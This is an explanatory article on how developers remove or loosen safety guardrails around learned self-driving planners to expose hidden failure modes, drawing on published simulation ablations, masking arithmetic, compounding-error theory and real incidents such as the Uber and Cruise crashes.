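# Removing Safety Guardrails to Find Failure Modes in Learned Self-Driving Planners

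## What is a guardrail in a self-driving system, and what does removing it mean?

The planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides, several times a second, where the car will be over the next few seconds and how fast it will travel. Its output is a trajectory, a sequence of future positions and speeds. Engineers used to write planners by hand, as rules and weighted penalties. Many newer systems instead use a learned planner, a neural network trained on examples of driving. Many developers add guardrails, which are rules or mechanisms outside the learned planner that can block, change or replace its trajectory for safety.

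Guardrails prevent crashes, but they also hide what the network would have done without them. Developers therefore sometimes remove one during a test and study the failures that appear. Removing one component and comparing the system with and without it is called an ablation. First-hand public accounts of removing guardrails on open roads to find failures are scarce, and loose wording makes them harder to judge, because a guardrail described as "off" may have been off in a simulator or in a real car in traffic.

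### From sensors to steering

As a self-driving car prepares to turn right at a city junction, its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds, and prediction software estimates where each object will move. A map supplies the lanes and road edges, and a router supplies the instruction to turn right.

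The planner takes all this in and produces a trajectory. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a system built at Waymo in which the network received the scene as a set of images seen from above, with other road users drawn as boxes, and predicted the car's future positions one after another. A separate controller then worked out the commands for the steering wheel and pedals. Bansal and colleagues had the network output a path partly because two vehicles may need different commands to follow the same one.

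A guardrail usually sits between the planner and the controller. Suppose the planner cuts a corner so tightly that the inside rear wheel would pass over the kerb. A guardrail against leaving the road compares the planned trajectory with the map, detects the overlap, and sends the controller a safer trajectory, so the passengers feel an ordinary turn. Niendorf and Agon (2021) report this kind of fault in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco*, where early models at their company, Woven Planet, crossed the inner lane boundary on turns and left the road.

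End-to-end systems merge these stages into one neural network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data into a trajectory or driving commands. These systems can still have guardrails on their output. NVIDIA says the software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, uses an end-to-end system for the core driving and a conventionally engineered safety stack that runs in parallel. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions a separate onboard layer that verifies the learned driver's trajectories.

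### Learning to drive by imitation

Most learned planners start from recordings of people driving. Developers cut the recordings into short scenes, give the network the beginning of a scene, and compare the trajectory it produces with what the human driver did next. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes training Woven Planet's planner on 300 hours of driving. The training minimised the summed distance between the predicted and human positions, plus penalties for sharp curvature and for jerk (the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers feel as a jolt).

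A small gap in training is weak evidence of good driving. The recordings cover only situations that human drivers got into, but on the road the network's own small errors put the car in others. If the car starts a right turn 20 centimetres too tight, it may be in a position that no recorded driver was in at that point of a turn, so the next trajectory is partly a guess and the error can grow. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) therefore treats low error on recordings held out of training as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a planner can drive.

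Networks also learn the wrong cues. Bansal and colleagues describe a planner that stops at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. This works in the recordings, where a human has always begun to brake, but when the network is driving, the car never starts to slow and so never stops. To correct this, they hid the car's past movement in half of the training examples.

More data fixes some of these faults. Niendorf and Agon suspected that their training set had too few turns, so they added recordings of turns, and the car then kept to the centre of its lane. But Bansal and colleagues had 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, and their purely imitative planner still got stuck behind a car parked in a narrow street, or hit it. They had to add artificially disturbed trajectories, some of which ended in collisions or off the road, and penalise such outcomes.

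Recent work shows the same weakness. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained one small network in several ways and tested it on nuPlan, a simulation benchmark built from human driving in four cities. Trained by plain imitation, it scored 32.36 when the surrounding traffic reacted to the car. The same network scored 86.51 after training in simulation with a reward for staying close to the recorded driver's path and speed. The more elaborate imitation planners in the comparison scored 77 to 83, so plain imitation is a weak baseline, but the training method evidently matters a great deal.

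An engineer can't use any of this to predict which corner the planner will cut next. A trained network has no line of code about the distance to the kerb that someone could read and correct, as a hand-written planner does. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) gives this opacity, and the tendency of learned planners to fail in rare situations, as reasons to put readable guardrails on any learned planner in the real world. Recordings of competent professional drivers also leave out rare situations, so they contain almost no examples of a wheel on the pavement.

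### Kinds of guardrail

A filter removes unsafe trajectories from a set of candidates before the network chooses one. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter built at the self-driving company Motional. A hand-written generator produces candidates along the route, usually 50 to 150. The filter tests each candidate as if the car followed it for one second and then braked firmly, while every other vehicle braked hard at 3.5 metres per second squared. It removes the candidate if the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres. The network ranks the remaining candidates by how closely they resemble human driving.

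This filter has no rule about the edge of the road and hardly needs one, because every candidate from the generator leads back to the route. A developer would learn little about corner cutting by switching the filter off, since other hand-written parts would still prevent it.

A fallback layer lets the network draw whatever it likes and checks the result. In SafetyNet the checks cover the car's physical limits, likely collisions and traffic law, and one of the legal checks is for leaving the drivable surface. If the network's trajectory passes, the car follows it. If any check fails, the layer generates a set of lane-aligned alternatives, discards those that fail the same checks, and picks the one nearest to the original:

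τ = argmin ‖τ̄ − τᵢ‖

Here τ̄ is the network's trajectory and the τᵢ are the safe alternatives. The car that was about to cut the corner instead makes the legal turn most similar to the one it had planned. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) applies the same idea one step later, replacing an unsafe driving command with the closest safe one.

Heim and colleagues, also at Motional, use an optimiser to adjust the planner's proposal. Their software fits a smooth curve through the rough proposal and searches sideways from points along the curve until it meets map cells marked as not drivable. Those cells set hard limits to the left and right. Model predictive control, a standard control method, then finds the sequence of steering changes and jerk values that minimises a combination of discomfort and departure from the proposal while staying inside the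 limits. This makes the tight right turn wider. Because an optimiser may alter almost every trajectory a little, there is often no single intervention to count, so a developer has to measure the distance between the proposal and the final path.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) comes from the vehicle maker and works independently of the planner. It brakes hard, without the driver, when its sensors detect an imminent collision. The head of the US road-safety regulator, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, calls it standard on almost all light vehicles. The same article reports truckers' complaints that their brakes fired at the shadow of an overpass. This is a false alarm, in which a guardrail acts when there is no danger. The opposite error is a missed hazard. AEB would do nothing about the cut corner unless something stood on the pavement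 there, because it is designed to respond only to imminent collisions.

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) separates rules built into a model's architecture from rules that an external safety system applies. Here, only the external rules count as guardrails. SafetyNet's network, for example, ends in a small motion model that clips jerk and curvature to what the car can physically do. This clipping stays in place when the fallback layer is off, so ablation results for the "planner alone" still include some built-in protection.

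### Off, loosened, delayed or only logging

Engineers can weaken a rule in several ways that sound alike. The table shows four of them for the rule against leaving the road surface, using illustrative numbers.

| Change | What the rule still does | What happens at the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Nothing | The wheel crosses the kerb |
| Threshold loosened to allow 30 cm of overlap | Checks every trajectory against a laxer limit | A shallow cut goes through; a deep one still triggers a correction |
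| Action delayed by one second | Detects the fault on time and corrects it late | The wheel is probably on the kerb before the correction comes |
| Log-only mode | Checks and records, but does not control the car | The wheel crosses the kerb, and a record shows when the rule would have acted |

At five metres per second, a modest speed for a turn, a car travels five metres during a one-second delay, which may be most of the corner. But a delay can also give a brief false alarm time to pass before the system acts on it.

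The car follows the same path whether a rule is switched off or in log-only mode, but log-only mode records the corrections the rule would have made. After the first missed correction, the car is somewhere the rule would never have let it go, so later entries partly count the consequences of that first error. The term "log-only" is also ambiguous unless the reader knows which component is logging. If the planner is in log-only mode while a person drives, its bad turn is recorded but not carried out.

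Real systems mix these changes. Heim and colleagues suggest relaxing their optimiser in steps as a planner matures. At first the car must yield to anything predicted to cross its path. Later it may also pass ahead, which loosens a constraint. The last two steps switch constraints off: the optimiser first ignores moving objects, then road edges too. The word "relaxed" covers both kinds of change, and a planner that cuts across the road edge on bends would be exposed only at the final step.

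### Where the test takes place

The cheapest tests are open-loop, meaning that the planner receives a recorded scene and returns a trajectory that no car follows. A developer can count how many of these trajectories cross the kerb, but cannot see what the planner would do next once a wheel was on it.

In closed-loop simulation, the car's own actions change what happens next. If the simulated car mounts the kerb, the planner has to cope from there. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replayed data to walking into a video in which the traffic does not react to the car, and favours simulation in which other drivers respond. Many tests fall between replay and fully reactive simulation. Phan-Minh and colleagues let their own car move freely but replayed all other road users from the log, so a car that drove more slowly than the recorded human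 could be hit from behind by a vehicle that could not react. They therefore regard the resulting safety score as a lower bound. Simulation also makes it easy to choose how much of the system to include. Niendorf and Agon describe running the learned model alone, with its rule layer, or with the motion controller.

A closed track allows testing with real tyres and brakes while keeping the public out. Heim and colleagues used one to stage encounters between their car and a vehicle ahead. A safety driver sat in the car to watch the system and take over when it erred. The driver had to prevent two collisions when the constraints for moving objects were off, but needed no such intervention when they were on. The team still kept this learned planner off public roads, because it braked and accelerated uncomfortably and tended to stay put after stopping.

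Other people on a public road have not agreed to take part in a test. Phan-Minh and colleagues drove the Las Vegas Strip with and without their filter, after simulation and closed-course tests and with a trained operator at the wheel. The operator had to take over in certain zones in both conditions, and also overrode the planner twice for undesired behaviour when it ran without the filter. Such public-road comparisons are rare. This one covered fewer than 20 miles of route in total, far too little to estimate a failure rate, and its stated aim was to validate the planner in real traffic.

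### Why someone removes a guardrail

Developers can turn off the same guardrail for different purposes. When the purpose is discovery, the developer is looking for failures, so a test in which the planner cuts the corner is a success. Someone has arranged to record the failure and find its cause, and something else, such as a simulator or a safety driver, provides the missing protection.

Developers also remove guardrails that cause false alarms and a rough ride, or that can make the car hesitate where a human would have gone. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the company had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported from the preliminary investigation. This kind of removal is meant to improve comfort, and anything it reveals about the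 planner is incidental.

A developer may also leave out the guardrail from the start for simplicity, since a single end-to-end system has fewer parts to write and maintain. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on such systems introduces risks. Waymo sells the alternative, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The design choice he criticises is permanent, unlike removing a guardrail temporarily for a test.

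Removing the human safety driver is also different from removing a guardrail, though the arguments for the two are similar. Waymo maintains that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals situations that human supervisors might unconsciously smooth over. But Waymo's driverless cars keep their automatic checks running, whereas the Motional car on the Strip had its filter off and a trained person ready to take the wheel.

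## How does a guardrail hide a planner's failures?

A car can drive well while its planner keeps making the same mistakes, because the guardrail corrects them before they have visible effects. Engineers call this masking. Part of the problem is that corrected mistakes go uncounted, which a good record of the corrections can largely fix. The rest is harder to undo, because a correction also changes where the car goes next.

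### Fewer visible errors

Suppose a planner errs at a rate r and the guardrail catches a share c of the errors in time. Someone who watches only the car's behaviour sees errors at the rate

r(1 − c)

In an invented example, a planner makes 10 errors per 1,000 miles, and 1% of them are of one rare kind, such as clipping a kerb that juts out into a turn. With the guardrail off, the rare error appears about once in 10,000 miles. If the guardrail catches 95% of errors of every kind, one in twenty of the rare errors gets through, and observers see one about every 200,000 miles.

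A developer who drives 10,000 miles with the guardrail off may still miss an error that occurs once every 10,000 miles on average. If errors occur independently and once in M miles on average, the chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−N/M). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, N/M must be ln 20, or about 3. The developer therefore needs about 30,000 miles with the guardrail off, or about 600,000 with it on, when the error shows up only once every 200,000 miles.

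A better guardrail makes this problem worse. At c = 99%, the required distance grows a hundredfold instead of twentyfold. Progress also becomes hard to see. In the example, a new planner that makes half as many errors lowers the visible rate only from 0.5 to 0.25 per 1,000 miles. In closed-loop simulation, Vitelli and colleagues found few safety events with their fallback layer on, even when the planner had trained on less than 50 hours of driving. They consider this an advantage because it lets a team put an immature planner on the road. But it also means that a team can learn little about the planner's maturity from a clean road record.

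Real guardrails catch some kinds of error more often than others, so masking distorts the mix of visible failures as well as their number. The clearest public figures are for human safety drivers, who mask failures the same way guardrails do. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact between a Waymo car and another road user or object over 6.1 million miles with a trained operator and 65,000 miles without one, all on public roads around Phoenix. Eighteen contacts actually happened, and another 29 occurred only when Waymo simulated what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over.

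The real and simulated contacts were mostly of different types. Of the 16 rear-end contacts, 14 really happened, while 14 of the 15 angled contacts, where two vehicles' paths cross or one vehicle turns into the other's path, occurred only in simulation. Presumably an operator can brake before two paths cross but can do little about a car approaching from the rear. A reader who saw only the real contacts would conclude that the cars' main problem was being hit from behind. Nearly all the contacts involved a mistake by another road user, so the figures measure what the software would have failed to avoid, not only its own errors. Waymo set out to publish a safety record and revealed the hidden contacts in the process.

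### Familiar states and compounding error

The formula assumes that r is the same whether the guardrail is on or off, which is doubtful. When a guardrail widens a turn that the planner made too tight, it also brings the car back towards the middle of the lane, where training data are plentiful. Nobody then sees how the planner behaves from the position where its mistake would have put the car.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) explains how one mistake can lead to many more. Suppose a network trained by imitation chooses wrongly with probability ε at each step in situations the expert met. If it stayed in such situations, it would make about Tε mistakes over T steps. But after a first mistake, such as starting the right turn 20 centimetres too tight, the network may go on choosing wrongly until the end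 of the run. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and lead to up to T more, so the expected total can be as high as T²ε. This growth is called compounding error.

At ten decisions a second, a ten-second manoeuvre has 100 steps. If ε is one in a thousand, the naive estimate is 0.1 mistakes per manoeuvre and the worst case is 10. The worst case is an upper bound, but Ross and Bagnell had earlier constructed a problem in which the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the number of steps.

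The extra cost grows more slowly if recovery is easy. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes every action after it. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε, provided that ε is now measured in the situations the network itself gets into. If the expert can return to normal within a few steps, u stays small however long the run is. A guardrail that steers the car back to its lane within a second or two provides a similar recovery. The comparison is loose because the theorem concerns an expert rather than a layer of rules, but it suggests how a planner can look steady behind a guardrail even if its errors would compound without one.

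In a video game with a kart track floating in space, a controller trained on a human's laps kept falling off. Training on more laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed the human recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the trained controller had no examples of what to do right up against one and often got stuck there. A method called DAgger fixes this by letting the learner act, recording the situations it gets into, asking the expert what to do in each, and training again on everything collected. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

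A similar reset had gone largely unnoticed in driving simulation. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger asked why imitation planners did so well on long routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, although nobody had trained them to recover from steering errors. These planners received target points, which are map positions in the centre of the lane about 30 metres apart. The team trained one planner with target points and another with plain commands such as "turn right". The planner with target points completed 84% of its routes on average, compared with 56% for the one with commands. When the team forced the car out of its lane, the planner with target points steered towards the nearest one, which brought the car back to the centre.

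Target points are an input, not a guardrail, but they hid the planner's compounding error as a guardrail can, and only removing them exposed it. The planner had learned to recover from its errors by steering toward the next target point, which could also make it cut a turn when that point lay beyond the corner.

The planner's behavior after its own mistakes is also valuable training data. In *Validity Learning on Failures*, Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024) let a planner at Huawei run in simulation until it reached its goal or failed, and collected the scenes from the failed runs. They then trained it to prefer any trajectory that broke no safety or traffic rule. This extra training raised the success rate on 220 CARLA scenarios from 48.7% to 72.3% when applied to the failure scenes, but only to 49.2% when applied to the expert's scenes. A guardrail that prevents the failures would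 also keep such scenes out of the data.

Even this method shows only the beginning of a drift, because Arasteh and colleagues cut their recordings into 12-second pieces and start each piece with the car back where the expert was. They keep the pieces short because the replayed traffic stops making sense once the car has strayed far from the recorded path.

Researchers still disagree about how strongly errors compound in practice. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run when actions are continuous, as steering is, even in systems that seem easy to control. It also finds that sufficiently varied expert data avoids the problem. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found a large effect with 100 demonstrations of a robot task, but a comparatively modest one with 200 to 1,000. A planner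 trained on hundreds of hours of data with artificial disturbances may therefore recover well from most small errors, though this remains in doubt for rare situations, where it has the least data.

### Planners trained behind a guardrail

Masking can also mislead training. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards for its own actions, a guardrail that corrects a dangerous action also keeps the network from experiencing the consequences. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) studied this with simulated robots that had to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or each other. A filter replaced each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, so many different proposed actions, some of them reckless, led to the same harmless result. A standard learning method overvalued the reckless ones. When the robots trained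 with the filter were run without it, they collided in 98% of episodes.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a milder version of the same result. When the guardrail was removed, networks trained behind it committed more safety violations than conventionally trained networks. Gadipudi and colleagues avoided this problem by training their robots on the filter's corrected actions instead of the proposed ones, and on the filter's outputs in invented near-collisions. After this training, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without the filter.

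These robots have simple motion, and a planner that only imitates human recordings never trains with a guardrail. The problem could still arise if the developer later retrained the planner on the fleet's own driving and kept only the successful outcome of each guardrail correction. Testing with the guardrail off would then reveal failures that the guardrail had helped to create.

### What a trigger log recovers

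The case for removing a guardrail is much weaker if the guardrail keeps a trigger log, a record of every time it acted. A fallback layer has to examine each trajectory anyway, so saving the rejected ones, along with the rule each broke and the surrounding scene, takes little extra work and puts nobody at risk. In the invented example, the log would contain 95% of the rare errors, which almost cancels the effect of the formula.

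| What the developer watches | Rare error appears once in | Miles for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| The car, guardrail off | 10,000 miles | 30,000 |
| The car, guardrail on | 200,000 miles | 600,000 |
| The trigger log, guardrail on | about 10,500 miles | about 32,000 |

The log can also help engineers find the causes of failures. Vitelli and colleagues reviewed their simulated triggers by hand. They traced contacts with the lane boundary to the planner's tendency to cut corners, and predicted collisions to the network not accounting enough for the size of large vehicles such as buses. Near traffic lights, the planner sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic, which they attributed to the artificial disturbances in its training data. They based all these diagnoses on cases where the fallback layer had prevented the collision.

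When a filter removes candidates before the network chooses, as Motional's does, a log of only the removed candidates does not show whether the network would have picked one of them. If the log includes the full set, the developer can find out afterwards by having the network rank it, again without any risk.

A guardrail's log records only the errors that its rules describe. The guardrail that Vitelli and colleagues built set no limit on how close the car could come to a lane boundary, so it would not react to a car driving too close to the line. Because the guardrail does not correct this error, anyone watching the car can still see it. Switching the guardrail off helps to find such errors only if they occur in places that the guardrail normally keeps the car out of.

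The more serious gap is that the log can't show what the planner would have done next if the guardrail hadn't intervened. An entry may record that the planner proposed to cross the kerb, but not whether it would have steered back half a second later or carried on along the pavement. Two planners could produce identical logs even if one recovers from nearly all its errors and the other from none.

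For the same reason, the number of triggers is a poor measure of danger. Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of the cases where Waymo's automated driving was switched off. Most of those cases had nothing to do with safety, so the figure is not a false-alarm rate, but it shows that interventions can far outnumber prevented crashes.

Simulation can continue a logged drive a little past the moment of takeover. Waymo started from the recorded position, speed and sensor data at that moment and ran the same software version that had been driving. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, Waymo replaced the recording with a model of human reactions. This let a driver behind brake for the simulated car, rather than run into it as in a plain replay.

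Waymo simulated only the seconds after each takeover, and Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also says that knowing how people would have reacted to the car is critical to deciding whether a collision would have occurred. Even with these simulations, a log cannot show how the planner would have behaved over a longer period after an uncorrected error, or how the people around it would really have responded.

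### Failures that the guardrail causes

A guardrail can also cause failures, which disappear when it is removed. If it causes them at a rate g, the observed failure rate is r(1 − c) + g, where r is the planner's failure rate without the guardrail and c is the fraction of those failures the guardrail prevents. If a guardrail prevents ten failures and causes eight, removing it raises the total by only two, so a developer has to compare each type of failure separately, not just the totals.

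Some failures arise from the planner and the guardrail together. In one simulated run that Vitelli and colleagues describe, the planner had drifted close to the line dividing the road, which no rule forbade. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed. The fallback layer took over, but from that position it could not keep a comfortable distance to the side.

Corrections can also lead a planner into situations it was not trained on. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) found that outside safety mechanisms change a learned robot controller's actions in ways absent from training, which makes the robot's behaviour unpredictable. So a correction does not always return a system to familiar states. Their guardrail keeps the robot on its planned path and only brakes along it, and it achieved up to 68% better task success than guardrails that react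 by changing the motion. By analogy, a guardrail that slows a car in its lane should disturb a learned planner less than one that pushes the car sideways.

The most serious public case happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but hit her. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software then misclassified the impact as a side collision. This triggered a manoeuvre meant to reduce further risk by pulling the car out of traffic, and the car dragged her forward as it pulled over. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

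The pull-over manoeuvre made this failure possible, but a car that stays in a live lane after every collision creates other dangers. Cruise kept the manoeuvre and changed how the software chose its response to a collision. The estimated rate of the failure was so low that no test drive with the manoeuvre switched off would have been long enough to reveal the fault by chance.

Unneeded braking is a more ordinary example, though harder to attribute. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists eight public-road collisions that may be related to unexpected hard braking with another road user close behind. Possible causes were a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead, poor predictions of the follower's path, and less precise sensing at close range. Cruise disputed the regulator's conclusion, and the report does not distinguish braking by the planner from braking by a guardrail, so the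 case supports only the general point that caution can cause crashes.

Some rules do harm only when many cars follow them at once. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but may request a confirmation check before proceeding. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and their requests created a backlog. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the resulting delays sometimes added to congestion. The company had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. Switching off the checks in one test car would probably not have exposed the problem, because one car's requests do not create a backlog.

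## What appears when the guardrail is switched off in simulation?

In simulation, a developer can switch a guardrail off and let every resulting crash happen. Several teams have published comparisons of planners with and without a guardrail. In every comparison described here, collisions rose without it, by between a fifth and a factor of twenty. Most of the teams wanted to show how much their guardrail helps, so they counted the extra failures but seldom investigated the causes, which a developer looking for failure modes most needs to know.

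### SafetyNet with and without its fallback layer

The fullest early account is of SafetyNet, Woven Planet's 2021 system. Vitelli and colleagues recorded 380 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco and divided it into 25-second scenes. They trained the planner on 300 hours and tested it on the other 80. In each test scene, the planner and the motion controller drove a simulated car calibrated to match the real one. Other road users followed their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid a collision.

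The team ran the planner with the fallback layer on and off and recorded whether each of five events happened in each scene. The rates below are per 1,000 simulated miles. Time headway is the time the car would need to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now.

| Event | Definition | Layer on | Layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Less than 5 cm from a road boundary, a fixed obstacle or another road user | 4.6 | 91.5 |
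| Close call | No collision, but less than 25 cm from another road user, under 1.5 s to collision, or under 1 s of headway | 45.0 | 74.5 |
| Discomfort braking | Jerk below −5 m/s³ | 24.2 | 312.8 |
| Passiveness | More than 5 m/s slower than the human driver, and behind the human's position | 277.0 | 213.9 |
| Deviation from route | More than 10 m from the centre line of the route | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without the layer, collisions were twenty times as frequent and discomfort braking was thirteen times as frequent. Close calls rose by only two-thirds, but a scene with a collision cannot also count as a close call, so some close calls presumably became collisions. Collisions and close calls together more than tripled, from 49.6 to 166.0. Passiveness fell by 23% because the layer makes the car drive more conservatively.

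The collisions in this twentyfold rise include coming within 5 cm of the edge of the road, so an unknown share of the 91.5 may be wheels near kerbs rather than cars hitting cars. The factor of twenty is also imprecise, because there were few collisions with the layer on. Assuming the car averaged 15 miles per hour, 80 hours would be 1,200 miles, and the two rates would correspond to five or six collisions with the layer on and about 110 with it off. The increase is much too large to be chance, but the true factor could easily be 10 or 40.

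### Where the diagnoses came from

Which failures the layer had been catching depends on what it checks. It checks jerk, acceleration and steering against physical limits that come from tests of the real car, and the team usually tightened these limits for comfort. It also rejects trajectories that break traffic law, lead to a predicted collision, or leave too small a gap, time to collision or headway. It replaces a rejected trajectory with the safe alternative closest to the planner's proposal, which may hold a speed, hold a distance or make an emergency stop.

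The main reasons for rejection in simulation were leaving the drivable surface, hitting a moving road user, keeping too small a gap, steering too abruptly, and hitting a fixed obstacle. These are the rules that fired, but one rule can catch errors with different causes. Through manual review, the team identified the failure modes described earlier: cutting corners, misjudging large vehicles (although the planner's input included their size), and failing to yield near traffic lights.

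The team identified the planner's errors with the fallback layer on, by reviewing the layer's record of rejected trajectories. Turning the layer off in simulation showed how often the planner's errors led to collisions. The team does not report retraining the planner to confirm its explanations for the errors.

Switching off the layer showed how the planner improved with more training data. Vitelli and colleagues trained versions on 5, 50, 150 and 300 hours of driving and ran each without the layer. Those trained on less than 50 hours were unstable and crashed far more often, left the route or stood still. The 300-hour version was much better, but collisions fell only slowly with more data, and passiveness levelled off. The average open-loop error four seconds ahead also fell by smaller amounts, from 2.52 metres with 5 hours to 1.22 with 150 and 1.18 with 300. With the layer on, safety events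 stayed rare for every version, which would have hidden both the improvement and its slowing.

Some failures got past the layer, such as the drift towards the dividing line described earlier. The team says this was because the layer had no rule about closeness to lane boundaries and did not allow enough for uncertainty in its predictions of other road users.

The team kept the layer on for more than 150 miles of driving on public roads in downtown San Francisco, supervised by safety drivers. The layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. If the simulated rates held on the road, 150 miles would bring about 14 collisions without the layer and fewer than one with it. At 15 miles per hour, the layer would have been in control for about 47 minutes. That is a lot of time for preventing 14 collisions, so many of the interventions probably addressed lesser faults or were unnecessary.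 The drive was a demonstration of the whole system and included no comparison with the layer off.

### Smaller differences with other designs

Removing Motional's safety filter had a much smaller effect. Phan-Minh and colleagues tested their planner on 3,000 ten-second scenarios with replayed traffic. Without the filter, the share of scenarios in which the car hit a vehicle in front rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, or from about three scenarios to nine. The share in which it came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead rose from 0.6% to 1.7%. The team does not describe what went wrong in the additional collisions.

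The effect was small partly because the hand-written generator still offered only trajectories that led back to the route, and partly because training had made the network cautious. To choose the training example for each scene, the team removed candidates that might be unsafe, then picked the one closest to the human's path. When the team skipped the removal step, the trained planner hit a vehicle in 3.6% of 1,000 scenarios, compared with 0.1% for the standard version. Removing the network's time-to-collision information raised the rate to 5.5%. Both changes did more harm than switching off the filter in the finished system. An ablation at run time is therefore weak evidence about safety rules that have already shaped the training.

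A more recent ablation comes from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), which combines an extended version of FlowDrive, a learned planner, with PDM-Closed, a hand-written one. A verifier rejects any proposal that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds, assuming that all other road users keep their current velocity. A scoring function chooses between the proposals that pass. If neither passes, the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

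The team tested this system on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios with reactive traffic. Removing the verifier raised the number of at-fault collisions from 16 to 40. The average score, out of 100, fell only from 94.18 to 92.82, so a developer looking only at the average could easily have missed the extra collisions. With the verifier on, emergency braking was rare because both proposals failed the check in just 197 of 166,806 time steps. More often only one failed, and the car could follow the other.

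These figures don't isolate the learned planner. The hand-written planner was still making proposals when the verifier was off, and any of the additional collisions could have resulted from those proposals. The scoring function also still penalised predicted collisions, so part of the protection remained. A more direct comparison is between two strengths of guardrail on the learned planner alone. It had 25 at-fault collisions with its original built-in check, which worked only below 5 metres per second and braked half as hard as the stricter verifier, and 15 with the stricter verifier. The team does not report a figure for the learned planner with no check.

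Le Large and colleagues examined each of the 16 collisions that remained with the verifier on. Ten were faults of the benchmark that no planner could have avoided. In five of these, the car started in or just before an inevitable crash, and in the other five it met objects that flickered in and out of the recorded data. Of the remaining six collisions, four came from noisy perception or the assumption of constant velocity, and two were the other road user's fault. If the ten unavoidable collisions also happened without the verifier, as they should have, then switching it off raised the number of avoidable collisions fivefold, from 6 to 30, compared with a two-and-a-half-fold increase in the raw counts.

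To find failure modes, the team should have inspected the collisions that the verifier had been preventing rather than this set, because those would reveal what the planners tend to get wrong. The team describes only one of them, in which a vehicle turned left across the car's path at a junction and both planners proposed to carry on into it. It gives only a count of the others.

### Unfamiliar objects and layouts

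Failures that a guardrail hides may occur mostly in situations the planner has not seen before. Fail2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, tests this with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts familiar from training, while the other changes their appearance and arrangement.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* used these pairs to test TransFuser v6, an end-to-end system trained by imitation. The guardrail has five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and sharp steering at speed. The system completed 81.3% of unfamiliar routes cleanly with the guardrail and 70.7% without it. On familiar routes it did slightly better without the guardrail, at 93.3% compared with 92.3%.

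The guardrail had therefore been hiding a weakness in generalisation. A combined measure of success and progress fell by 9.8% from familiar to unfamiliar routes with the guardrail on, but by 18.4% with it off. Testing only with the guardrail on would have shown about half of the learned system's drop in performance.

Without the guardrail, collisions with fixed parts of the scene rose from 7.7% to 15.0% of routes, those with pedestrians from 3.0% to 6.3%, and those with vehicles from 3.3% to 4.7%. If the percentages refer to the 300 runs on unfamiliar routes (three on each of 100 routes), vehicle collisions rose only from 10 to 14, which could be chance. The unguarded scores come from a public leaderboard and the guarded ones from the team's own runs, so small differences, such as the one on familiar routes, may reflect the setup rather than the guardrail.

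The paired design narrows down the cause of a failure more than most ablations do. If the system passes one route and fails its twin, the cause must be the appearance or position of the objects, apart from random variation between runs. In two examples illustrated in the paper, the learned system accelerated towards an object it did not recognise, and towards a painted wall as if the road continued through it. The guardrail caught such cases because its radar check responds to any solid object on the planned path. The paper does not explain each of the remaining collisions in this way.

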